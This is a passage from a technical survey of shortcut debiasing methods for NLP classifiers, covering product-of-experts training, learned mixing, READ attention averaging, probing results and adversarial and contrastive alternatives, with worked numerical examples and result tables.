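So the best main model depends only on the task evidence, but it also loses the class prior, $P(y)$, and predicts as if all labels were equally common. Suppose 80% of training examples have label A and 20% have label B, and the task evidence in some example is twice as likely under B as under A. The odds given the task evidence are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favor of A. The main model leaves out the 4-to-1 prior, so it gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of B.

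That answer is better if the labels are balanced at test time, but worse if A is still four times as common. Multiplying the main model's output by $P(y)$ and rescaling would restore the prior.

Clark and colleagues ignored the $P(y)$ factor and gave a different reason for each kind of task. In MNLI, the labels are about equally common. In their reading-comprehension experiments, the labels are positions in a paragraph, and their biased model could not easily learn a general preference among positions. In visual question answering, they wanted to remove the class prior anyway. For HANS, which combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into a "non-entailment" label, they reweighted the biased model's training data so that entailment and non-entailment counted equally.

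A year later, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) handled the class prior explicitly in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. During training they multiplied three factors, one from each model and one for the class prior, so that neither model had to learn the prior. At test time they kept the main model and the prior.

### An example with two labels

Suppose a task has two equally common labels. In one example, the task evidence alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, and the shortcut alone gives it 0.9, or 9 to 1. If the evidence and the shortcut are independent given the label, their odds multiply to 21 to 1, so an ordinary model that fits the training data perfectly would give the correct label a probability of about 0.95. In PoE training, the biased model already supplies the odds of 9 to 1, so the main model has to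 supply 21 divided by 9. That is 7 to 3, or 0.7, the same probability that the task evidence alone gives.

Now suppose the shortcut points to the wrong label with the same strength. Given the full input, the odds of the correct label are 7 to 27, so the ordinary model's probability for that label falls to 0.21. The biased model's odds for it are now 1 to 9. Dividing 7 to 27 by 1 to 9 gives 63 to 27, which is still 7 to 3.

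| Probability given to the correct label | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary model | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Debiased main model | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The example also shows that debiasing can lower accuracy on data like the training set. Suppose every input has evidence of this strength, so that the task evidence points to the correct label 70% of the time and the shortcut does so 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the ordinary model follows the shortcut, because odds of 9 to 1 outweigh odds of 7 to 3. Its accuracy is 90% on data like the training set, 50% if the shortcut becomes random and 10% if the shortcut reverses. The debiased model scores 70% in all three cases. On data like the training set, it scores 20 points lower than the ordinary model even though its training worked perfectly, because the shortcut is informative there.

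### What the argument assumes

The two parts of the input enter the decomposition symmetrically, so it does not determine which one is the shortcut. If the biased model were trained on the task evidence, the main model would learn the shortcut.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, proved that training data alone is not always enough to identify the shortcut. They considered families of datasets; within each family, the datasets differ only in how the shortcut relates to the label. For any learning algorithm, there is a family in which one fixed predictor is 90% accurate on every dataset, but the algorithm, trained on one of the datasets, does no better than chance on another. The proof constructs two families such that any model that beats chance on every dataset in one family does worse than chance on some dataset in the other. The families share a dataset with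 identical inputs and labels, so training on it cannot reveal which family it came from. Any model learned from that dataset must therefore do no better than chance on some dataset in at least one of the families.

The argument also assumes that the biased model captures only the shortcut. If it captures task evidence as well, the division removes that too. In the two-label example, a biased model that used the whole input would already give odds of 21 to 1, and the best main model would give each label a probability of 0.5. Real biased models fall between these two cases. He and colleagues pointed out that a bag of words doesn't determine a sentence's meaning but does narrow the possibilities, so a classifier built on it owes some of its accuracy to legitimate evidence.

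In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues trained a smaller but still capable model on the full input, froze it and used it as the biased model. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because the smaller model had learned much more than the shortcut. The biased model's probabilities must also be accurate, since the division passes any error in them on to the main model.

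The formula for $p^*$ describes a main model with unlimited data and enough capacity to represent the answer. If the full input settles the label, $P(y\mid x)$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, so dividing by $b$ changes nothing. The best debiased and ordinary models are then both right every time, and there is no shortcut problem to solve. Some language examples are ambiguous, and Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that people's labels for them form a distribution instead of a single answer. But most NLI pairs are clearer than that, and ordinary BERT still fails on many clear pairs in HANS, which the formula alone does not explain.

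For clear examples, the decomposition is better read as describing the evidence a model has extracted so far. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* how a network may learn an easy shortcut first and depend on it until it has trained for long enough. While the task evidence the network has extracted is still weak, the shortcut determines many of its predictions, as in the two-label example.

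Examples that contradict the shortcut put extra pressure on the main model even if the input fully determines the label. Liu and colleagues describe this pressure as a required margin.

### When the main model cancels the biased model

Clark and colleagues tested the independence assumption with a third synthetic version of MNLI, called Dependent. As in the Indicator version, they began each hypothesis with a token for one of the three labels. In 80% of the training examples, the token matched the correct label 90% of the time and the hypothesis ended with "0". In the other 20%, the token was random and the hypothesis ended with "1". The biased model received only the first token.

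The ending indicates whether the token is reliable, although it doesn't predict the label by itself. The token and the ending are therefore related even among examples with the same label, which breaks the independence assumption. The main model receives the whole hypothesis, so it can use the ending to predict when the biased model will be wrong.

Overall, the token matches the label 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × ⅓ = 79% of the time, so a biased model that can't see the ending would give the token's label 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. Suppose that the sentences themselves give no clue. To find what the main model should learn, the formula for $p^*$ divides the true probabilities by the biased model's and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the ending is "1", the true probabilities are one third each, and the main model should give the token's label only 0.06. It overcorrects because it has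 to offset the biased model for the ensemble to give all three labels equal probability. If the ending is "0", the true probability of the token's label is 0.9, which is more than the biased model gives it. The main model should then give that label 0.55 to make up the difference, so it keeps part of the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues found the overcorrection. When the ending was "1", the PoE model gave the token's label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given it 33%. The effect was smaller than 0.06 would suggest because the sentences usually do contain clues. In their explanation, the main model learns to subtract the biased model's expected output from its own to cancel the biased model's effect on the ensemble. This helps during training, but at test time the main model still makes the subtraction even though the biased model has been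 removed.

On test data with random tokens, PoE reached 71.85%, compared with 63.23% for ordinary training and 78.86% for a model trained on random tokens. It therefore recovered 55% of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, down from about 85% on the Excluder data. On test data where the shortcut still worked, PoE scored 84.98%, six points more than the model trained on random tokens, and it could only have gained those points by still using the token.

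Natural data can have the same problem. In MNLI, many exceptions to the word-overlap rule contain negations, so a main model could use negations to predict when a biased model based on overlap will be wrong.

### Learned mixing

If the main model can tell when the biased model is unreliable, one solution is to let it say so openly. Clark and colleagues added a weight, $g(x)$, that sets how strongly the biased model counts for each input:

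$$e = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\,\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,w\cdot h(x)}\right).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its logits, and $w$ is a learned vector. The function on the right, called softplus, keeps the weight positive, so the ensemble can't reverse the biased model's prediction. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PoE, and a weight of 0 gives ordinary training. The weight acts as an exponent on the biased model's odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 at a weight of 0.5 and 81 to 1 at a weight of 2. The paper calls this method "learned-mixin".

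On Dependent, learned mixing removed most of the problem, as the next table shows.

| Training | Random tokens | Shortcut still works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.23% | 87.90% |
| Reweighting | 69.81% | 85.50% |
| PoE | 71.85% | 84.98% |
| Learned mixing | 75.75% | 77.70% |
| Learned mixing with entropy penalty | 75.79% | 76.65% |
| Unbiased | 78.86% | 78.86% |

The mixing weight was 0.00 on examples with random tokens and averaged 1.91 on the rest, where the token was reliable. A weight above 1 makes sense there, because the biased model gives the token's label a probability of only 0.79 when the true figure is 0.9. By calculation, though, a weight of about 1.45 would have been enough. Learned mixing gave the token's label 34.5% on average, close to the ideal 33%. It also scored 76.29% and 77.80% on the Indicator and Excluder data, where independence held, which was no worse than PoE.

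However, Xiong and colleagues note that the formula for the best main model no longer holds once the weight is trainable. For any weight $g$, a main model proportional to $P(y\mid x)/b^{g}$ produces the same ensemble and therefore the same loss. In the two-label example where the shortcut is right, the main model could give the correct label a probability of 0.70 with a weight of 1, 0.875 with a weight of 0.5, or 0.95 with a weight of 0. With a weight of 0, the main model is an ordinary model that has learned the whole shortcut, and its training loss is the same as in the other two cases.

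Clark and colleagues found that training did sometimes end up there. To prevent it, they added an entropy penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_k z_k \log z_k.$$

Entropy, $H$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a weight of 0, the biased model's contribution is even, so the entropy is at its maximum, which is 0.69 for two labels. If the biased model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33 at a weight of 1 and to 0.07 at a weight of 2. The penalty therefore discourages switching the biased model off.

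The penalty made a large difference on Adversarial SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test with distracting sentences. The biased model scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving rarer words more weight. In the version that ignored pronouns and numbers, the mixing weight on AddSent averaged 0.13 without the penalty, so the biased model had almost no influence, and 5.16 with it. Clark and colleagues thought such a high weight was possible because this biased model is very weak. It gives every word in a sentence the same score, so the ensemble can often scale it up a lot. On a test made from TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, the penalty raised the average from 0.25 to 5.01.

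The penalty keeps falling as the weight rises, so it can push the weight past 1. In the two-label example, with a weight of 2, the best main model would give the correct label a probability of only 0.21 when the shortcut is right, which again overcorrects. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, therefore matters. Clark and colleagues had no development data with a similar shift, so they tuned $\lambda$ on the test sets, which they acknowledged as an important caveat. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 on two of the synthetic datasets to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD.

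The weight seems to track the biased model's reliability on natural data too. In visual question answering, the biased model received only the question type and predicted the usual answer for that type, such as "no" for questions that begin "Is this a". Learned mixing without the penalty gave the biased model a weight of 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense as an answer. Across the test data, the rank correlation between the weight and the biased model's expected accuracy was 0.77.

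In 2020, Clark and colleagues tried to make the independence assumption true instead of working around it. They trained a smaller and a larger model together and required each to predict as well as possible from its own features. If both models learned the same shortcut with odds of 9 to 1, their product would give odds of 81 to 1, which fits the training data badly. Training would have to remove the shortcut from one of them. An extra loss on the smaller model encouraged it to keep the simple patterns, so that the larger model would lose them.

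### Does the factorization hold in text?

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) analyzes a toy grammar in which the assumption holds for one shortcut and fails for another. Each sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza was delicious", and the label is the sentiment. If people tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi, the word "pizza" predicts positive sentiment. But among sentences with the same label, the subject (the shortcut) is independent of the adjective phrase (the task evidence), so the Bayes decomposition is exact.

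Negation is different because the verb and the adjective are strongly dependent once the label is fixed. A positive sentence in this grammar has either a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was great") or a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"), so the verb determines which kind of adjective follows. $P(y\mid x^t)$ also makes little sense here, because it would mean predicting sentiment from the sentence apart from its negation.

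Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argued that most shortcuts studied in language tasks, like negation, are necessary for the label but not sufficient. They call a feature necessary if changing it would probably change the label, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce the label. A director's name in a film review is neither. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary, because without it the sentence would no longer contradict a premise saying that the differential compounds over time. It isn't sufficient, because many sentences with "not" don't contradict their premises. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually turns an entailment into something else. Joshi and colleagues concluded that such features interact with the rest of the text, and that their relationship with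 the label is not simple enough to justify enforcing independence.

This undermines the original justification more than it undermines the method, because there are ways to justify the same division without independence. Liu and colleagues asked which classifier does best when every combination of label and shortcut counts equally, however rare it is in the training data. They called this measure group-balanced accuracy. If each input has exactly one shortcut value $a$, the best classifier picks the label with the highest

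$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y,a)} = \frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid a)\,P(a)}.$$

Since $P(a)$ is the same for every label, the best PoE main model makes this same choice when the biased model outputs $P(y\mid a)$. The derivation doesn't assume that the shortcut and the task evidence are independent, and the main model doesn't have to ignore "not". It can make full use of the word's meaning, as long as it doesn't favor contradiction just because "not" is more common in contradictions.

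Xiong and colleagues derived the same factorization from assumptions that Guanhua Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 about how a dataset becomes biased. Suppose the shortcut alone does not predict the label in an original pool of examples. Someone then picks a label for each example from the shortcut alone and keeps only the examples whose real label matches. Dividing by the biased model's output undoes this selection and recovers the relationship between the full text and the label in the original pool. Word overlap fits this account only in part, because shared words are some evidence of entailment even in unbiased data. PoE would remove that legitimate evidence along with the bias.

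These justifications also depend on an assumption, which for group-balanced accuracy is that the texts within each combination of label and shortcut have the same distribution at test time as in training. Dependent violates it. In its training data, the ending "1" appears on about 62% of the examples whose token is wrong and only 8% of those whose token is right, so even after balancing, "1" is a sign that the token is wrong. Using that sign raises group-balanced accuracy, but in Clark and colleagues' test data the tokens are random and the ending doesn't help predict whether the token is right. HANS also violates the assumption, because many of its sentences have constructions that are rare in MNLI.

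*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a predictor trained as if the shortcut and the label were independent can do worse than one that ignores the input. Such predictors work well when each feature depends on the label or on the shortcut, but not on both. They can fail when a feature mixes the two, such as a measurement equal to the label minus the shortcut, plus noise. The paper proves that this failure can't happen if knowing the shortcut adds nothing to what the model's features already reveal about the label. A text contains its own shortcut, so the full text meets this condition, but a network's internal summary of the text may not.

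Even with a correct objective, the main model still has to learn the rare combinations. Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT. They split MNLI into pairs with high and low word overlap and balanced the labels within each group so that overlap no longer predicted the label. They then trained on one group and tested on the other. Models trained on high-overlap pairs still did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. When the researchers grouped examples by whether a meaningless "!!" appeared at the end, accuracy hardly differed between groups.

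Joshi and colleagues argue that high-overlap and low-overlap entailments require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may require only knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same, while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. A model that has seen few low-overlap pairs cannot learn such facts from a better loss function, so they suggested using more examples of the rare patterns or larger models.

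## Why are the models combined at the output logits, and what does that leave unchanged inside?

PoE training combines the two models only after each has scored every label, so the loss depends on the main model's inner layers only through those scores. Combining them this late keeps the method simple and gives it a basis in probability. But it also means the main model's inner layers can still encode a shortcut that its predictions no longer rely on.

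### Reasons for combining at the output

The Bayes decomposition multiplies probabilities of labels, and adding log-probabilities at the output computes that product. The numbers in a hidden layer are not probabilities of labels, so the decomposition gives no rule for combining them. This argument is theoretical, but a comparison of PoE with RUBi by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues bears on it. RUBi, a method from visual question answering, also combines the models at the output, but it turns the biased model's scores into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the main model's scores by them, which is not the product the decomposition needs. On FEVER-Symmetric, RUBi improved BERT's accuracy by 1.1 points and PoE improved it by 9.8, so combining the models at the output is not enough by itself.

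A practical reason is that the labels are the only thing any two models of a task share. BERT-base represents a sentence pair with 768 numbers, while a word-overlap classifier may have only five input features. These numbers do not correspond, but both models output three probabilities. Clark and colleagues therefore wrote that the biased model can be any kind of predictor. For one question-answering dataset, they built it around a pretrained tagger that finds the names of people, places and other entities. To test this flexibility directly, He and colleagues paired three main models (BERT, DA and ESIM) with three biased models (a hypothesis-only BERT, a bag-of-words classifier and a classifier with handcrafted features). Their method consistently beat ordinary training on the challenge sets, especially when the biased model captured the shortcut that the challenge set targeted.

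Combining at the output also doesn't prevent the correction from reaching the rest of the main model. For any trainable weight $\theta$ in it, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k \big(e_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,\frac{\partial m_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

A weight's gradient depends on the gradient on each logit, which the biased model changes, and on the weight's effect on that logit. Every weight that influences the logits therefore gets a corrected update, including those in the lowest layers. This follows from the chain rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the updates remove the shortcut from those layers.

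He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. also gave a reason in 2019 not to intervene deeper in the model: removing a shortcut's features from its representation of a text could lower its accuracy, for the same reason that deleting the words themselves does. Karimi Mahabadi et al. had some evidence for this. On SNLI hard, with an older sentence encoder called InferSent as the main model, PoE scored 7.4 points higher than a method that tries to remove those features. None of the three 2019 papers compared the product at the output with a similar combination deeper in the network.

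### The objection from attention

Wang and colleagues tried such a combination in 2023, in the part of BERT known as attention. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector. Its layers update these vectors repeatedly, and attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the resulting summary of the text for token $i$, are

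$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A special classification token at the start of the input collects information from both sentences in this way, and the output layer computes the logits from its final vector.

A shortcut can enter through the attention weights. For instance, if the classification token gives most of its attention to words that occur in both sentences, the output layer receives little information about the words that differ. Wang and colleagues argued that PoE corrects such patterns only weakly, because the logits are highly compressed and the correction may lose information on its way down to the attention weights.

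The correction starts as three numbers that always sum to zero, whereas BERT-base computes 230,400 attention weights for a 40-token sentence pair (12 layers × 12 heads × 40 × 40). This difference in size alone doesn't show that the correction is too weak to change attention, because ordinary training also adjusts attention through three such numbers, and BERT still learns the shortcut. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much of the correction reaches each layer.

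The objection is more convincing as a claim that the loss doesn't determine how the model produces its logits. Many different attention patterns can produce the same logits, and the PoE loss is the same for all of them. The objection is also stronger when the biased model shares layers with the main model, because the shared layers then keep the information the biased model needs.

### How READ debiases attention

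Wang and colleagues' method, READ (residual attention debiasing), keeps the product at the output and also averages the two models' attention weights. The biased model uses the lower layers of the main model and has its own output head, the small classifier that produces the logits. In the shared layers, each model has its own query and key matrices, but all other weights are the same. Because the models share the value matrix and receive the same token vectors, their attention weights apply to the same value vectors, so averaging the weights makes sense.

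The combined attention is a weighted average of the main model's attention $a_m$ and the biased model's attention $a_b$:

$$a_e = (1-\alpha)\,a_m + \alpha\,a_b, \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the shared layers with the biased attention and compute the biased model's prediction, $p_b$.
2. Run the main model with the combined attention and compute its prediction, $p_m$.
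3. Multiply $p_b$ and $p_m$ and rescale the result to get the ensemble prediction, $p_e$.
4. Minimize the sum of the cross-entropy losses of $p_e$ and $p_b$. The loss on $p_e$ treats $p_b$ and $a_b$ as constants, so it cannot change the biased model's prediction or attention to suit the ensemble.

At test time, the main model uses $a_m$ alone, and the biased attention and output head are no longer needed.

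The word "residual" has the same meaning as in He and colleagues' method. If training favors a certain combined attention, the main model has to supply whatever the biased attention does not:

$$a_m = \frac{a_e - \alpha\,a_b}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose the best combined attention over three tokens is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the biased attention is 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the main attention should be about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, which puts slightly less weight on the token the biased model weights most. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it should be about 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43. Too high a ratio can therefore push the main model's attention away from a token needed for the prediction. Wang and colleagues name this kind of over-debiasing as a risk of the method.

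This part of READ has no equivalent of the Bayes decomposition, because attention weights are not probabilities of labels and the training data doesn't contain a correct attention pattern to fit. It can only be justified by experimental results.

### Why multiplying attention fails

Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the two attention distributions, as PoE does with label probabilities, made training unstable and caused the models to fail. They explained why with an example of two tokens. The combined attention is $10^{-8}$ on the first token and $1 - 10^{-8}$ on the second, while the biased attention is $10^{-6}$ and $1 - 10^{-6}$. If the combined attention is a product, the main attention must be proportional to the ratio of the two:

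$$a_m \propto \left(\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-6}},\ \frac{1-10^{-8}}{1-10^{-6}}\right) \approx (0.01,\ 1).$$

Rescaling gives about 0.01 and 0.99. The paper prints 0.99 and 0.01, apparently in reverse order, and concludes that the division turns a probability near 1 into a low one and vice versa. In the correct order, the first token's attention rises about a millionfold but only to 1%, so the probabilities are not reversed.

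If the biased attention on the first token in the example were $10^{-10}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the ratio would be 100 to 1, and the main attention on that token would be 0.99. Both biased weights would be practically zero, and the difference between them could be noise on an uninformative word, but it would move the main attention from one token to the other. With the weighted average, the same change would alter the main attention by only about $10^{-7}$.

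### READ's results and the share due to attention

The table gives READ's results with BERT-base, averaged over five runs. Scores are accuracy for MNLI and FEVER and F1 for QQP and PAWS.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.8 | 60.2 | 87.0 | 57.7 | 88.4 | 44.0 |
| READ, main model alone | 79.6 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 68.7 | 84.5 | 46.7 |
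| READ, ensemble prediction | 83.6 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 55.3 | 87.7 | 44.8 |

The main model gained 12.9 points on HANS and 11.0 on FEVER-Symmetric. The gain on PAWS was 2.7 points, not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.7 between runs. In-distribution accuracy fell by 5.2 points on MNLI and 7.8 on FEVER, more than with any other debiasing method in Wang and colleagues' comparison. They suggested keeping the biased model and using the ensemble prediction when in-distribution accuracy matters more. That recovers most of the lost accuracy but gives up most of the robustness, and on FEVER-Symmetric the ensemble did worse than ordinary BERT.

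These results don't show how much the attention step contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not test READ with the product at the output but without the averaged attention. Their closest comparison is with the framework READ builds on, which Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues presented in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021). Wang and colleagues describe it as a one-stage version of PoE, but it reweights examples instead of multiplying predictions. It scored 71.2% on HANS and 83.2% on MNLI. READ scored 1.9 points higher on HANS and 3.6 points lower on MNLI, so most of its gain on HANS is possible without averaging attention.

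Wang and colleagues also measured how the classification token distributes its attention on PAWS. On average, ordinary BERT gave a word that occurs in only one of the two sentences 0.25 percentage points less attention than a word that occurs in both, while READ gave it 0.27 points more. The change was in the intended direction for both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. But they measured only one layer and did not report the same figure for a model with PoE only at the output, whose attention may also have shifted.

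Ghaddar and colleagues separate output and internal corrections more cleanly, although they study a different pair. Their biased classifier takes its input from the third of BERT's 12 layers and computes a weight $a_i$ for each token. At the output, the method reduces the weight of examples for which this classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.8. Inside the network, it adds random noise to each token's vector in the third layer, in proportion to $a_i$. This makes it harder for the later layers to use the tokens that the biased classifier relies on most. The researchers then switched off one correction at a time.

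| Corrections | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Internal noise only | 84.0 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Reweighting only | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| Both | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |

Reweighting alone raised accuracy on HANS by 6.2 points, and noise alone raised it by 0.4. Adding noise to reweighting raised it by another 2.6 points. Results on the other two challenge sets were similar, with reweighting accounting for about two-thirds or more of the total gain. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned their settings on the challenge sets, so the gains may be overstated. Still, the comparison suggests that an internal correction is useful mainly when added to one at the output.

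### Debiased models still encode the shortcut

The inner layers may keep a shortcut if the loss doesn't require them to discard it. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from a trained model's internal vectors. They fine-tuned BERT with and without debiasing, froze it, and trained a linear probe on the classification token's final vector to predict whether an example contained the feature behind a shortcut, whatever the example's label. The three features were a negation word in the hypothesis or claim, and the lexical-overlap and subsequence patterns that HANS targets. Half the examples in each probing dataset had the feature, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

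Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe with enough training data may succeed even if the information is hard to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression. Imagine sending someone the yes-or-no answers for all the examples when the recipient already has the model's vectors. Without a probe, each answer takes one bit. With one, the sender can train it on the first 2% of the answers, use its predictions to shorten the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. Compression is the length of the message without the probe divided by its length with the probe:

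$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}.$$

A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help, and a compression of 4 means each answer takes a quarter of a bit on average. A probe that learns from few examples gives higher compression, so the measure reflects how easy the feature is to extract.

The next table shows results for full word overlap on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, serves here as a biased model.

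| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| BERT with ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| PoE, overlap features as biased model | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| PoE, TinyBERT as biased model | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap much easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still, even though the debiased models relied on it less. Within a single method, debiased focal loss, overlap also became easier to extract, as measured by compression, when $\gamma$ rose from 1 to 4 to strengthen the debiasing.

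The effect varied in strength. For negation words, PoE with a hypothesis-only biased model raised compression from 3.5 to 5.2 on SNLI, but on FEVER, PoE raised it only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.12. On SNLI, some debiased models had lower compression for overlap than ordinary BERT and still did better on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation between compression and improvement on the challenge set in six of seven combinations of feature and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation words on MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models, so the evidence that debiasing fails to remove shortcuts is stronger than the evidence that better debiasing makes them easier to extract.

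Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* and found the same thing. On MNLI, PoE raised the probe's accuracy for overlap from 88.8% to 92.4%, and reweighting raised it to 90.4%.

### How a model can encode a shortcut without using it

A probe can detect information in a vector that the output layer does not use. Suppose the classification token's vector contains two numbers: $s$, which is 1 if the hypothesis fully overlaps with the premise and −1 otherwise, and $t$, which measures the task evidence for entailment. A biased output layer might compute the entailment logit as $2t + 2s$, while a debiased one could compute it as $2t$ from the same vector. The debiased model's predictions no longer depend directly on overlap, but a probe can still recover $s$ perfectly from either model.

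The PoE loss depends only on the logits, so changing the output layer in this way lowers the loss as much as removing $s$ from the vector would. In a real network, the shortcut and the task evidence are less neatly separated, but training can still leave the shortcut in the vector whenever the vector has more dimensions than the output layer needs.

This explains why the shortcut may remain, but not why it should become easier to extract. One possible reason is that the model has to detect exceptions to the shortcut in order to handle them. To recognize that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", a model has to compare word order in two sentences that share their words, and information about overlap may help. Another possible reason is the cancelling behavior that Clark and colleagues found on their Dependent data. A main model can offset the biased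 model's prediction only if it can roughly estimate that prediction, which may lead it to encode the shortcut clearly. The probing experiments did not test either explanation.

Mendelson and Belinkov noted that the increase isn't necessarily bad. Their negation probe, for example, detects whether a sentence contains a negation word, which a model needs to know to work out what the sentence means. They also used nine standard probes, for properties such as verb tense and sentence length, to check whether debiasing had made linguistic information in general easier to extract. Compression on these was about the same as in ordinary fine-tuned BERT, so the increase was mostly specific to the shortcuts.

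A debiased model's vectors still contain the shortcut, so they are not themselves debiased. A new output layer trained on them with the original data and the ordinary loss could learn the shortcut again.

### Adversarial removal

The most direct alternative is to train the encoder, which produces the model's vectors, so that a classifier cannot find the shortcut in them. In adversarial training for NLI, a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learns to make that prediction harder.

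A single adversary often fails to remove the information. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used up to 20 at once. With $n$ adversaries, the encoder minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{adv},i},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between doing the task and defeating the adversaries. They trained on SNLI with InferSent, which encodes each sentence separately. Afterward, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new hypothesis-only classifiers on its vectors and recorded the highest accuracy among them.

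For vectors of 2,048 numbers, these new classifiers reached 66% accuracy without adversarial training, 62% after training with one adversary and 53% with 20. Always guessing the most common label would give about 34%, so much of the shortcut remained. It was easier to remove from smaller vectors. With 256 numbers, training with five adversaries lowered accuracy from 65% to 42%.

Even these reductions depend on the type of classifier used to detect the shortcut. Both the adversaries and the new classifiers were linear. When Stacey and colleagues trained non-linear classifiers on the frozen vectors instead, accuracy went back up to 66% for vectors of both 512 and 2,048 numbers, so training had mostly made the shortcut harder for linear classifiers to detect. Using non-linear adversaries reduced this accuracy to 60% and 62%, respectively.

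Stacey and colleagues also compared their accuracy gains with those Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported for PoE across 13 NLI test sets. Compared with ordinary training, training with 20 adversaries raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points and PoE raised it by 1.2. Nearly all of that difference came from two datasets converted to NLI from other tasks, on which the ordinary model's accuracy was only 38% and 30%. Without those two, the average gains are 0.6 and 0.5 points, respectively. PoE did better on SNLI hard, the test closest to the shortcut, gaining 4.2 points compared with 1.7. But it lost 3.9 points on the ordinary SNLI test set, where the adversarial method gained 0.8.

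Adversarial removal also applies to fewer shortcuts. It works for the hypothesis-only shortcut because InferSent produces a separate vector for the hypothesis. Word overlap involves both sentences, so no single part of the input can be given to the adversary. Clark and colleagues could therefore compare their methods with adversarial ones only in visual question answering, where the shortcut lies in the question alone.

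### Contrastive training and CURE

Lyu and colleagues' method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), moves examples relative to each other instead of trying to defeat a classifier. Its loss pulls the vectors of some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart. A biased TinyBERT helps to choose them:

- **Pairs to pull together** have the same label but differ in the shortcut. For each example, the method looks among those that the biased model got wrong with a probability of at least 0.6 and takes the 150 that are least similar.
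- **Pairs to push apart** include examples with different labels that the biased model represents most similarly. The method selects these again after each pass through the data, because the influence of a shortcut changes during training.

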